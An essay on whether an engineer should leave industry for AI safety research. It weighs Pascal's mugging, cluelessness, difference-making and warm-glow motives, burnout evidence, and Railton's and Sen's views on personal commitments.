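Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should wager on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises ten quadrillion units of happiness in return. If Pascal gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, its expected value is 10,000 units. If he is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. Almost everyone still thinks Pascal should keep his money.

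One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. People are bad at judging very small probabilities, so without such a rule, anyone can exploit them by inventing a large enough reward. Some people think advocates of AI safety careers exploit them in the same way, by asking for a whole career in return for a minute chance of saving billions of lives.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that people who work in AI safety put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or 50%, which are ordinary probabilities. This reply is incomplete as a guide to what one person should do. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) imagines that God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heads in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the stranger is still a mugger,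 because the chance that handing over the wallet makes a difference is tiny.

For the engineer's side of this comparison, Hazem's inputs imply that a new researcher lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 54 million. With Samotsvety's actual forecast of 25% in place of Hazem's 0.75%, the reduction becomes 1 in 1.6 million. The illustrative model with an ideal workforce of 100,000 implied about 1 in 59,000. The reduction is very small on all three estimates, but the largest is almost a thousand times the smallest.

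People often act on chances this small. *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (Wiblin, 2015) compares safety research to voting, or to joining the search for a malaria cure. *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* (Gregory Lewis, 2022) gives figures. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally because of engine failure, yet pilots plan for one before every take-off. The chance of casting the deciding vote in an election with *n* voters is roughly between 1 ÷ *n* and 10 ÷ *n*. With 150 million voters, about the number in an American presidential election, that is between 1 in 150 million and 1 in 15 million. Even the estimate of Hazem's most cautious researcher falls within that range.

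A comparison of expected values already takes into account that voting takes an hour and a career takes decades. Someone could still reasonably demand better odds for the career, but a minimum probability is a poor way to do so, because people can divide almost any large risk into pieces small enough to fall below it. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about 8 chances in a million of serious injury. A rule of ignoring risks below 1 in 100,000 would permit it every time, yet a person who did it once a day for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of being seriously injured.

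The same applies to researchers. Hazem assumes that another 15,000 researcher-years would remove 5% of the remaining risk. If that risk is 25%, the work would lower it by 1.25 percentage points, which is a 1 in 80 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It would be strange to call this work worthwhile for the group but irrational for every member, at least if the members care only that somebody prevents the catastrophe.

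The case does not depend on astronomical numbers either, since Hazem's researcher still saves about 150 lives in expectation if only people now alive count. The philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests a rough average of 10¹⁵ future people in *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, an interview by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020). With that number, a chance of 1 in 54 million is worth about 18 million lives. Nearly all of that value comes from a guess about the distant future, so the engineer has more reason to see the argument as a Pascal's mugging.

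A commenter on Lewis's essay thinks a probability is Pascalian more because it is poorly supported than because it is small. Astronomers might justify a one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping an asteroid with years of observations, whereas a mugger offers no evidence for his promise. By this test, the engineer's chance is somewhere in between. Forecasters have at least studied the probability of catastrophe, but the 5% per doubling is a guess. Lewis would lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then use the lower figure without discounting it further. This seems right, provided the engineer is confident that the work is more likely to help than to harm, because lowering the estimate would not correct a mistake about which it does.

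### Whether anyone can estimate the long-run effects

Every act has effects that nobody can foresee. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which delays others and eventually changes which children some couples conceive. Those children and their descendants live different lives from the people who would otherwise have been born.

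Such effects don't fade over time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. The good and bad effects don't cancel out either. If 100 effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, their total is typically about eight times as large as any one of them. With 10,000 effects, it is about 80 times as large. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than not helping her.

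She argues that expected value can still guide the choice despite this, because the reasons are symmetrical. Helping might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past might too, for exactly the same kinds of reasons. Both possibilities deserve the same probability, so they cancel out in the comparison. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

What troubles her is complex cluelessness, which arises when:

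- there are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be substantially better;
- there are also some reasons to think that the other act's would;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is giving away bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and the total effects of that change may matter more than the benefit to the children themselves. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad, and they are too different in kind to cancel out.

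AI safety research may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also speed up AI development. Johan's *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* suggests that if humanity survives, it may build a flourishing civilisation or take factory farming to other planets. Another of his examples is Open Philanthropy's early grant of millions of dollars to OpenAI, which may have raised the risk by helping to build a company that now competes to develop AI. A forecast over a thousand years deserves little confidence if funders cannot tell within ten years whether a grant did good.

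Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should not settle on one probability but keep a whole set of them. Suppose the engineer thinks that any figure from 40% to 90% is a reasonable chance that safety research helps. By the table above, the job is then worth anything from −330 to 1,320 lives. Compare it with an option that neither saves nor costs any lives. She considers three rules:

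- On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. The engineer may choose either option.
- On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any probability in the set. The engineer may choose neither.
- On a third rule, an act is definitely permissible if it passes the restrictive test and definitely impermissible if it is not best on any probability in the set. Here there is no fact about which option is permissible.

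The restrictive rule is hard to follow, since the engineer has to do something. The liberal rule is more sensible, and it allows the engineer to decide on the basis of integrity or love of the work. A sceptic would reject all three rules, arguing that a rational person chooses the probabilities that seem best and acts on them. Greaves admits that the sceptic may be right.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* later argued that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she thought. But in the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Greaves said that cluelessness is no special objection to caring about the far future, because it should also make people less certain about the value of helping in the short term. Similarly, the engineer's present job, writing software for the technology company, also has unforeseeable effects,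 so cluelessness gives no reason to prefer it.

One way to reduce the problem is to care about fewer effects. A commenter on Johan's post pointed out that preventing extinction looks good for everyone alive today on many moral views, even if its value over the very long run is unclear. An engineer who works on AI safety for the sake of the next few decades can leave aside the question of farms on other planets. They still have to judge whether the research makes those decades safer and compare it with other ways of helping people soon, such as reducing extreme poverty.

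### Acting on a weak estimate

Hazem's cautious inputs follow a method from MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. If even a low estimate favours the job, better information should only strengthen the case. The method works when the only uncertainty is how large the benefit is, but not when the job could do more harm than good, because 1,650 lives is then no longer a minimum.

Hazem also suggested that people comparing careers aimed at the far future should act on such an estimate only if one career looks at least five times better than another. A lead that large allows for some doubt about whether the work helps or harms. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, a 60% chance that the work helps reduces its expected value to a fifth of what it would be if the work were certain to help, which would just cancel a fivefold lead. At a 50% chance, the expected value is zero, so no lead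 is large enough.

Johan responds by spreading effort across several causes and moral views. He borrows an argument from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In the argument, ten worldviews each recommend a different cause, and one cause looks five times as good as each of the other nine. If returns diminish, a large funder should still support all ten causes. With logarithmic returns and no other funders, it would give 36% of its money to the best cause and 7% to each of the others.

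A commenter objected that this is advice for funders, not individuals, and the arithmetic supports the objection. One more person in a field of 2,000 raises its effort by 0.05% and lowers the value of the next person by about the same proportion, which is far too little to close a fivefold gap. An engineer who divided the week among three causes would also probably do all three jobs worse. Johan partly anticipates this by listing specialisation in one cause as a way to help a whole community spread its work across causes. He also recommends earning to give, or work that supports many causes, such as research into which causes deserve priority. Donors can divide their money more easily than workers can divide their time, and Rethink Priorities has set up a Cross-Cause Fund that divides donations for them.

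Another commenter pointed out that spreading effort over several causes is sensible only when there is some reason to support each of them. Safety work can therefore have a small place in a mixed portfolio if Johan thinks it is slightly more likely to do good than harm, but not if he has no idea whether it does good. Johan agreed, saying he was clueless about AI safety and leaned towards helping in ways that have shorter chains of effects, such as caring for family or local animals.

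Trying the work before committing to it is more useful to the engineer. Taylor assumes that a small share of researchers do most of the good, and that newcomers don't know whether they will be among them. They can enter the field, see how they compare with others, and leave if they seem unlikely to be in that group.

An invented example shows how much good a trial year can add. Suppose the engineer would do one unit of good a year by staying in industry and donating. In research, the engineer has a 20% chance of being excellent and doing five units a year, and an 80% chance of doing only half a unit. Over the six years to the end of 2032, the expected total is 6 units from staying, 8.4 from committing to research, and 10.4 from trying research for a year and going back if it goes badly. If the chance of being excellent is only 10%, the expected total from committing falls to 5.7 units, which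 is worse than staying, but the total from the trial is still almost 8. The example assumes that a year is long enough to tell whether the engineer is excellent, and that the old job, or one like it, will still be there.

After a year's trial, the engineer will know whether they are good at research and whether colleagues use what they produce, but not whether their work made a catastrophe less likely. They may also be less willing to ask, because, as Johan warns, people who have built skills, friends and a reputation in a field find it hard to accept evidence against it. Before starting, the engineer could therefore list signs that the work is doing harm, such as a company using the nonprofit's tests to justify an earlier release, and ask somebody as sceptical as Dickens to go through the list at the end of the year.

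## Wanting to do good and wanting to be the one who does it

During a trial year, the engineer might discover that the nonprofit's second choice would have done the job better. Someone who only wanted AI to go well would be glad to know and would step aside. Many people would also be disappointed, because they had hoped to be the one who helped. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this hope can lead people to make choices that are worse for those they mean to help.

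In their terms, a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it leaves the world better, while someone with a difference-making preference wants their own effect on the world to be as large as possible. The second aim is agent-relative, since each person wants the difference to be theirs. People who try to do good often talk as if the two aims were the same. MacAskill himself once wrote that effective altruism is about "trying to make the most difference you can".

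### Jacinta and Jon

Abdullah and Jacinta are each passing a pond when they see a child drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah would be the better one. Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to do good and wants to be the one who does it.

Jacinta cares about her direct causal impact, the good she brings about by her own actions. Comparing outcomes would instead mean measuring her counterfactual impact, the difference she makes compared with doing nothing. By that measure she should stay out of the water, because the child is safer with Abdullah. In a talk about the paper, Greaves applies the distinction to careers. Working at an animal shelter has a larger direct impact than earning to give at a bank, but the bank job does more for the animals if the donations pay for three shelter workers.

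An engineer who estimates counterfactual impact is already comparing outcomes, and so avoids Jacinta's mistake. But comparing outcomes can also go wrong, as the case of Jon shows. Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and can join the rescue at almost no cost to himself:

- if the disaster is severe, 20 people will die without his help and 14 with it;
- if it is mild, three will die without his help and one with it.

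Jon hopes the disaster is severe because he would then save six people instead of two, which means he is hoping for 13 more deaths. Greaves and colleagues compare him to a patient whose hope nobody would think sensible. The patient hopes for an illness that will take 14 years off his life even with treatment, rather than one that will take off one year, because treatment for the worse illness gives him back more years.

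Still, Jon does not decide how bad the landslide is. If he did, the extra deaths would count against his own impact, and he would choose the milder landslide. His preference cannot make him act badly, so the paper leaves open whether it conflicts with benevolence. In AI safety, though, a similar hope might do harm by affecting what people believe, because an engineer who wants their research to matter has a motive to accept the higher forecasts of catastrophe.

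### Caution about one's own impact

The paper's main target is difference-making risk aversion, a preference for a surer but smaller personal impact over a gamble with a higher expected impact. Mustafa, for example, has $1,000 to give. He thinks a charity distributing bednets and a charity treating parasitic worms each have a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, and that the bednets are slightly better in expectation. If he gives everything to one charity, he has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. If he splits the money and the two charities' chances are independent, that risk falls to 25%. Many people would split the money, even though giving everything to the bednet charity does more good in expectation.

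Evie has to choose between supporting a health charity and trying to reduce the risk of human extinction. She accepts that the second does far more good in expectation, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing, so she is drawn to the health charity.

A standard way to represent this caution is to count each additional life saved for slightly less than the one before. Suppose someone values their impact at the square root of the number of lives they save, so that saving 100 people is only ten times as good as saving one. On Hazem's inputs, a new safety researcher has roughly a 1 in 54 million chance of saving 90 billion people. The square root of 90 billion is 300,000, so the career is worth 300,000 ÷ 54 million, or about 0.006. The engineer now gives $30,000 a year, which would save 45 people over six years if it went to GiveWell's charities at $4,000 a life. If those 45 lives are certain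 to be saved, the gift is worth √45, or about 6.7. By this measure, the gift looks more than a thousand times better than the research, although the research saves 1,650 lives in expectation.

The result depends on what counts as making a difference. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened from lowering the probability of one. If lowering the probability is enough, the researcher is certain to do something worth 1,650 lives. The square root of 1,650 is about 41, so the research now looks six times better than the gift. An engineer who turns down research as too much of a gamble should therefore be clear about which of the two they want to be sure of achieving.

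Caution about the state of the world is a different attitude, and it gives Evie no general reason to prefer the health charity. Someone who fears very bad outcomes may want to spend more on preventing them, although Greaves and colleagues say that this kind of caution can favor either choice.

### Why the cautious choice can be worse for the world

The paper tests this caution with a coin toss. The numbers show how good the world will be, and *x* is a small positive bonus.

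| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Both A and B are certain to leave the world at 10 or better, and both have a 50% chance of reaching 20. Only B has any chance of reaching 20 + *x*. B is therefore at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach the highest. This is called stochastic dominance, and Greaves and colleagues think that any purely benevolent person must prefer the dominant option.

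Someone who looks at their own impact sees different numbers. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + *x* on tails. Anyone averse to risk in their own impact will choose A if the bonus is small enough. With the square-root rule they choose A when

√10 > ½ × √(20 + *x*),

which is true whenever *x* is below 20. (The 2022 working paper gives the limit as 2.5, but squaring both sides gives 40 > 20 + *x*.) If *x* is 19, A leaves the world at 15 on average and B at 24.5, and this person still chooses A.

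An AI safety researcher could face a choice like this. Suppose heads means other people's safety methods work and tails means they fail. A is a project that helps a little either way, and B is a back-up that helps only if the other methods fail. The cautious researcher rejects B because there is an even chance that nobody will need it, even though it does the most good when the world is in the most trouble.

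### Two researchers who both play safe

The paper's second test involves two people, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small harm, equal to the loss of *x* lives, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none, with equal chances. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, but nobody knows which.

If both choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain. If both choose the safe one, they also save four lives but do 2*x* of harm. Yet anyone who is averse to risk in their own impact will choose the safe project if *x* is small enough. Under the square-root rule, Rio and Renzo both choose it whenever *x* is below 1. If *x* is 0.9, they save the equivalent of 2.2 lives instead of four.

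In her talk, Greaves uses simpler numbers, which also fit two AI safety researchers. Suppose there are two untested methods of detecting whether an AI model is hiding its aims, and exactly one of them will work. Each researcher can either develop one of the methods, worth five units of good if it works, or improve existing tests, worth two units for certain. If both improve the tests, the field gains four units. If they develop one method each, it gains five for certain. But one of them will have spent years on a method that fails, and a researcher who badly wants to have achieved something may prefer to improve the tests.

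Real projects seldom fit together so neatly. If each method had an independent 50% chance of working, the two researchers could end up with nothing. That risk matters less in a larger field. If 100 researchers each took an independent gamble of this kind, they would produce 250 units on average, compared with 200 from improving tests, and would fall below 200 only about 2% of the time. Caution makes more sense if all the risky projects rest on the same assumption and would fail together.

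Greaves and colleagues conclude that preferences like Rio's and Renzo's cannot be purely benevolent. Benevolent people can also make choices that combine to give a worse result, for example because they are wrong about what the others will do or disagree about the facts. But Rio and Renzo would choose the worse pair of projects even if they knew each other's plans and agreed on every probability, so Greaves and colleagues attribute the result to their preferences.

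One of the paper's examples weakens this argument. Hong and Liu care only about how good the world is, but Hong is averse to risk and Liu is not. Greaves and colleagues construct a choice in which each does what seems best to them, and together they get a result that is certainly worse than another they could have had. They reply that benevolence may require one particular attitude to risk, or that the argument may need a narrower definition of failing together. They admit that the argument is not "entirely watertight".

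They find a similar problem with people who dislike guesswork. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba wins if she draws black, and Rochana wins if she draws red. A win from the first urn saves ten lives, and a win from the second saves slightly more. The experimenters draw one ball from each urn, so if both women bet on the same urn, exactly one of them wins. They are therefore certain to save more lives if both choose the second urn than if both choose the first, but a woman who wants known odds for her own bet may still choose the first. An engineer might avoid AI safety simply because they dislike not knowing their own odds of success, and other people may be worse off as a result.

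### Whether a meaningful life excuses it

The paper does not assume consequentialism or claim that difference-making preferences are immoral in general. It criticises Jacinta and Jon more sharply, but says that its main argument does not depend on that criticism. In the published version, Greaves et al. (2024) say that thinking in terms of making a difference is not strictly inconsistent with benevolence. Someone who simply maximises the expected difference they make avoids the problems with the coin toss and with Rio and Renzo.

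Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people with these preferences really want their own lives to be more meaningful. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant. Someone who gives up money and comfort to try to prevent extinction, but makes no difference, may feel the sacrifice was for nothing. Dietz's view that contributions make a life go better would support that feeling.

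The paper answers that people usually hope to find this meaning in being benevolent. Once they learn that their caution conflicts with benevolence, it is hard to see how acting cautiously could make their lives more meaningful. The paper contrasts this with Williams's case of Jim. People who think Jim should not shoot the villager can appeal to a moral reason other than benevolence, but many people who want to make a difference have no such reason.

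This argument is persuasive against people who think benevolence is their only motive, but much weaker against an engineer who openly wants both for AI to go well and to have helped. Sen's distinction between a goal coming about and a person bringing it about allows for both wishes. But the engineer has to admit that acting on the wish to have helped may leave other people worse off. In the coin toss with *x* at 19, choosing the certainty of having helped does 9.5 fewer units of good on average.

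The argument does not apply in the same way to someone who refuses a job at a frontier company on grounds of integrity. Greaves and colleagues accept that a person's direct part in an outcome may matter morally, and give integrity as an example. A wish not to take part in a wrong limits what a person will do to others, but a wish to be the rescuer does not serve that purpose, and in Jacinta's case it puts the child at greater risk.

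### Replies in defence of caution

People who favour this kind of caution can reply that they know far more about their own projects than about the world as a whole. The engineer may be able to tell whether a safety test works but not how the rest of the century will go. On this view, trying to make a reliable difference is a practical rule for doing good, as looking after one's own family can be.

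The coin toss counts against such a rule partly because Greaves and colleagues set it up so that B succeeds only on tails, when the world would otherwise be at its worst. If B's success were independent of how the world would otherwise fare, B would leave the world at 0, 10, 20 + *x* or 30 + *x*, each with a 25% chance, while A would never leave it below 10. A benevolent person who feared bad outcomes could then reasonably choose A.

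This reply is weaker than it looks, because when people are extremely unsure how good the world will be whatever they do, a gamble with a higher expected value can dominate the safer option, even if its success is independent of everything else. This doesn't hold if the gamble depends on a sufficiently small chance of an enormous gain. Dominance is therefore a better argument against being too cautious when choosing between two ordinary research projects than against the engineer who prefers to save 45 people now.

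Another reply is that this caution is not always about oneself. Suppose a foundation took $10 million from a programme certain to feed hungry children and spent it on a project with a 99% chance of achieving nothing. Many people would object. They seem to want somebody's efforts to succeed, no matter whose, and would probably not be worried about whether the foundation's director was leading a meaningful life.

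Yet if each foundation follows this advice separately, they can end up like Rio and Renzo. They avoid the problem if they are cautious about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues mention this solution but ask why the group should include only certain people. If it includes everyone, little is left of the wish to make a difference oneself.

People also give more credit, and more blame, for what happens than for what might have happened. They usually condemn a drunk driver who kills a child more severely than one who was just as drunk and got home safely. Anyone who thinks this is right could also think it better to have saved someone than to have had a good chance of saving them. But this view seems to give Jacinta full credit for the rescue. To avoid that, its defenders could give credit only to people who make a good outcome more likely.

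### What counts as doing nothing

Measuring an impact also requires something to compare it with. In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) is quite sympathetic to this kind of caution but thinks the usual version gives unfair weight to inaction or to a person's existing plan.

Suppose that any act has tiny, unpredictable effects on the weather. If the engineer does nothing, there will be a tornado on heads and none on tails. If the engineer acts, it will be the other way round. The chance of a tornado is the same either way, but acting prevents one on heads and causes one on tails. A cautious person gives more weight to causing a tornado than to preventing one, so they will do nothing. Since almost any act has side effects of this kind, the same caution could be a reason against doing nearly anything.

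The advice can also reverse when the default changes. Moving to the nonprofit is the gamble if the engineer's present job is the default, but once the engineer has accepted the nonprofit's offer, backing out is the gamble, even though the two jobs and all their effects are the same. St Jules considers this a bias towards the status quo.

One of several repairs he suggests is to give less than proportional weight to very large harms as well as very large benefits, so that the fear of doing harm no longer prevents people from acting. But Rio and Renzo would still choose wrongly, because neither risks an outcome worse than doing nothing, and both would still undervalue the chance of saving four lives.

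Another fix lists each option's possible results from worst to best, ignoring which side of the coin produces which, then compares worst with worst and best with best. In the first coin toss, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + *x*. B is now clearly better, and the tornadoes no longer matter. But this does not help Rio and Renzo. Whichever project Renzo chooses, the safe project offers Rio a guaranteed gain of 2 − *x* and the risky one a gain of either 0 or 4, so he chooses the safe project as before.

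St Jules also considers comparing every option with every other, so that none is the default. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The gamble nearly always saves one life fewer than the certain rescue, but the certain rescue has a tiny chance of saving almost a million fewer than the gamble, and a cautious person gives that larger loss much more weight. A method meant to make people careful can therefore favour the gamble, and St Jules thinks it could favour work on the far future even more strongly than expected value does. This doesn't show that caution is always a mistake, but the engineer can't yet use "I would rather be sure of making a difference" as a rule.

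### Experiments with money and time

Economists call the satisfaction people get from the act of giving "warm glow", and they call someone who cares only about the result a "pure altruist". A pure altruist should give less when others give more, but what others give should not matter to someone who cares only about warm glow.

In *Why Do People Give?* (2017), Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie tested this with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The students could give some of their money to buy books for the child. A foundation also gave a fixed amount, and nobody else was providing books. Each student made six decisions with different sums, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one of them at random.

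The key comparisons moved $6 from the student to the foundation. In one decision, the student had $46 and the foundation gave $4, while in another the student had $40 and the foundation gave $10. A student who cared only about the child would give exactly $6 less in the second case. When the foundation's gift was small, students gave 97 cents less for each dollar moved, which is not statistically different from a full dollar. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, they gave 82 cents less per dollar. The students therefore seem to have cared somewhat about their own giving, and more so when the child was already well provided for. The evidence for a difference between the two levels is only moderate (p = 0.07).

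Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then estimated how much each motive mattered. For the group as a whole, warm glow accounted for about 3% of the students' generosity. Individuals varied a great deal:

- 37 students cared only about what the child received;
- 33 cared about both the child and their own giving;
- eight cared only about their own giving;
- seven gave all or nothing so often that nobody could estimate their motives.

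Most of these students were very different from Jacinta. But by the same estimates, a student with $40 would be giving only for the warm glow once others had given the child about $62, which is more than the sums in the experiment. If something similar happens in AI safety, the wish to take part will matter more to newcomers as the field attracts more money and people.

The engineer's choice between research and donating is closer to an experiment on giving time. Brown, Meer and Williams (2013), in *Why Do People Volunteer?*, begin with a consultant who earns $100 an hour and spends an hour helping at a soup kitchen. The kitchen would probably gain more if she worked an extra hour and donated her pay. Yet according to the American survey data they cite, about 5% of full-time workers volunteer on a given day, for a little over two hours, and the figures are similar for the top and bottom quarters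 of earners.

High earners may volunteer because they enjoy the change, meet useful people or want others to see their generosity. Brown and colleagues designed their experiment to remove these reasons. Each participant chose one of ten charities and did a task to earn money for themselves or for the charity. The task was the same either way, and their choices were private. They could also donate anything they had earned for themselves.

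Participants strongly preferred to give by working directly for the charity, even when they earned 33% more by working for themselves. At those rates, an hour worked for the charity raised a quarter less than donating an hour's personal earnings would have. In other versions, where participants could give only time or only money, they were more likely to give, and gave more, when they could work directly for the charity.

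Brown and colleagues conclude that giving time produces more warm glow than giving money. This fits the small amount of warm glow among the students in Pittsburgh, who could give only money. Another possible explanation is that people find it harder to part with money they have already earned than to work for a charity. Someone who earns to give has to part with money every year, so the engineer should allow for this difficulty whichever explanation is correct.

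Both experiments involved small sums and short tasks, and they left out much of what a research career offers, including interesting problems and colleagues. They are evidence that some people value their own part in doing good, and that people will accept a worse result in order to give time. They don't show whether people are right to do so. A common preference may still be a mistake, and there may be nothing wrong with a preference for warm glow when it leaves nobody worse off.

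Wanting to do the work personally could greatly reduce how much good the engineer does. In the earlier example where the next-best applicant was 70% as good, donating half the salary did 1.75 times as much good as joining the nonprofit. An engineer who joined anyway would give up about 43% of the good they could have done, compared with the quarter that participants gave up for each hour they worked for a charity.

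## Deciding when both kinds of value count

An engineer who joins the nonprofit when donating would do more good accepts doing less good in order to do the work in person. Hardly anyone could defend an exact figure for how much good that is worth giving up, but people who care about both results and other values still have to decide. They could keep their personal commitments on the grounds that committed people do more good, or rank outcomes from their own standpoint. They could also weigh moral theories by how likely each is to be true, or trade impact against the rest of their life at a rate they accept.

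### Commitments that do more good than calculation

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) compares two devoted husbands. John says he looks after his wife because people should help where they are especially able to, and he knows her needs best. She might reasonably be hurt, since his reason is hardly about her. Juan says he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. When a friend asks about needier people he could help, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have such relationships, and that those who try to save it by themselves "get burned out, or lose touch".

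Juan may be what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person wants to lead the life with the best overall results but does not insist on making decisions by calculating results. Juan acts for Linda's sake, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton compares this with a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. The player learns to love tennis for its own sake and plays better, but he would have stopped trying to love it that way if he had played worse.

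Some commitments are strong enough to override a calculation a person has already made. In Railton's example, Juan and Linda live apart and meet every other week. One week she seems low, so he pays for an extra trip, even though he knows the money would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly but may still have the best character available to him. If Juan were the kind of man who could stay at home and send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda, and he might also become more cynical and do less good over his life.

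Like Juan's trip, the engineer's refusal to work at a frontier company could be the wrong act but come from a character that does more good over a lifetime than a willingness to work for anyone would. Railton can also give some credit for doing research in person, because he counts purposeful activity and autonomy as goods alongside happiness, but he gives the engineer's purposeful activity no more weight than a stranger's.

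This method makes personal commitments depend on whether having them does more good. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that moving the calculation into the background does not solve John's problem. They argue that whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on when a person would end it, and a consequentialist must be prepared to end it for the general good. Railton points out that nearly every commitment depends on something. People can love both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, although at most one of the two can always come first. This is a good reply about marriage but less convincing about integrity. An engineer who would join the frontier company as soon as refusing stopped doing more good does not have the kind of commitment Williams gave George.

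### Burnout and motivation

Whether committed people do more good is a factual question, and the evidence from AI safety is thin. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes, and discussed the results with 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question:

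- 68% had difficulty switching off from work;
- 59% had some experience of burnout;
- 52% said psychological difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness;
- 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Greenberg compares people who never rest to a runner who always goes at maximum speed and gets injured.

The answers fit Juan's remark about burnout, but the sample is probably not typical. Clearer Thinking advertised a survey about "psychological challenges", which would appeal most to people who had experienced some. The survey also had no comparison group from other demanding jobs, and people who consider leaving may not leave. Most importantly, it did not compare people who calculate their impact with people who simply love the work, so it cannot test Railton's claim.

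Figures on who stays in the field are no better. MATS says on a recruiting page that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, but it doesn't say how long ago they finished or why the others do something else. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people who completed AI safety fellowships, lists as an open question what share are still in the field after one, two or three years.

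*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes someone who came to a summer residency well connected and ready to make a major life change, but quickly burned out and went back towards a conventional career. Workload did not seem to fully explain this, since colleagues talked about AI over lunch and housemates worked on it too. A senior programme manager suggested that high moral stakes make it hard to stop, because there is always another reason to keep going. If that is right, believing that one's work has enormous expected value can reduce how much good one does. The writer is unsure how common such cases are, and thinks other high-pressure fields may have the same problems.

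Evidence from other professions is more plentiful but less direct. HealthDay's *Focus on Meaningful Work Protects Doctors From Burnout* reports on a survey of doctors at an academic medical centre, about a third of whom met the criteria for burnout. The rate was 54% among those who spent less than a fifth of their time on the work they found most meaningful, and 30% among the rest. The survey cannot show whether a lack of meaningful work led to burnout, since burned-out doctors may stop finding their work meaningful. Burnout was also strongly associated with wanting to leave. *Teacher career calling reduces burnout* cites research linking a strong sense of calling to less burnout among teachers. In the theory behind *Structural Relationships between Counselors’ Sense of Calling, Meaning of Work*, the benefit comes mainly from acting on a calling, not just from having one. An engineer who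 felt called to safety research but stayed in industry to fund it might therefore miss the benefit.

A study of over 10,000 cadets at the US Army's academy raises a difficulty for Railton. In *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets*, Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) found that cadets who valued military service for itself did better on measures such as staying beyond the required period and winning early promotion. This advantage was weaker among cadets who also had instrumental motives, meaning reasons external to the service. Railton's tennis player has both kinds of motive, and so does anyone who loves research but keeps it up only because it does good. It is unclear, however, whether the wish to prevent a catastrophe is instrumental in this sense, because preventing one is the whole purpose of AI safety work.

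The likely size of the effect also matters. If the engineer has a 10% chance of stopping each year, the rate used earlier for donations, they can expect to work 4.7 years by the end of 2032. At 20%, they can expect to work 3.7 years. A job that raised the chance from 10% to 20% would therefore have to do 27% more good each year to make up for the lost time. This is a sensible reason to turn down a job one would hate if it does only slightly more good each year, but not if it does ten times as much.

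### Ranking outcomes from one's own standpoint

Amartya Sen treats personal values as part of an outcome, arguing in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that a full description of an outcome includes who did what. He uses the example of Arjuna, a warrior in the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*, who hesitates before a battle because many people will die, he will do much of the killing himself, and he loves some of those he would be fighting. On Sen's view, Arjuna can judge the battle's outcome to be worse than a bystander would, because only Arjuna is responsible for his own actions.

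A simple formula shows how this works. For a person *i*, the value of an outcome is

*V*ᵢ = *G* − *w* × *P*ᵢ.

*G* is how good the outcome is impartially, *P*ᵢ is how much wrong person *i* does in bringing it about, and *w* is the weight of that wrong. In Transplant, where the killing saves four more lives than it takes, the doctor ranks the killing as the worse outcome if *w* is greater than four lives. An observer, whose *P* is zero, doesn't have to. Similarly, the engineer could rank a world with slightly safer AI below another world because they helped a frontier company in the safer world.

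The formula needs refining. If the doctor knew she would otherwise kill five people next week, it would imply that she should kill one today, because that reduces the total number of people she kills. Anyone who thinks she still must not kill the one has to give extra weight to what she does now.

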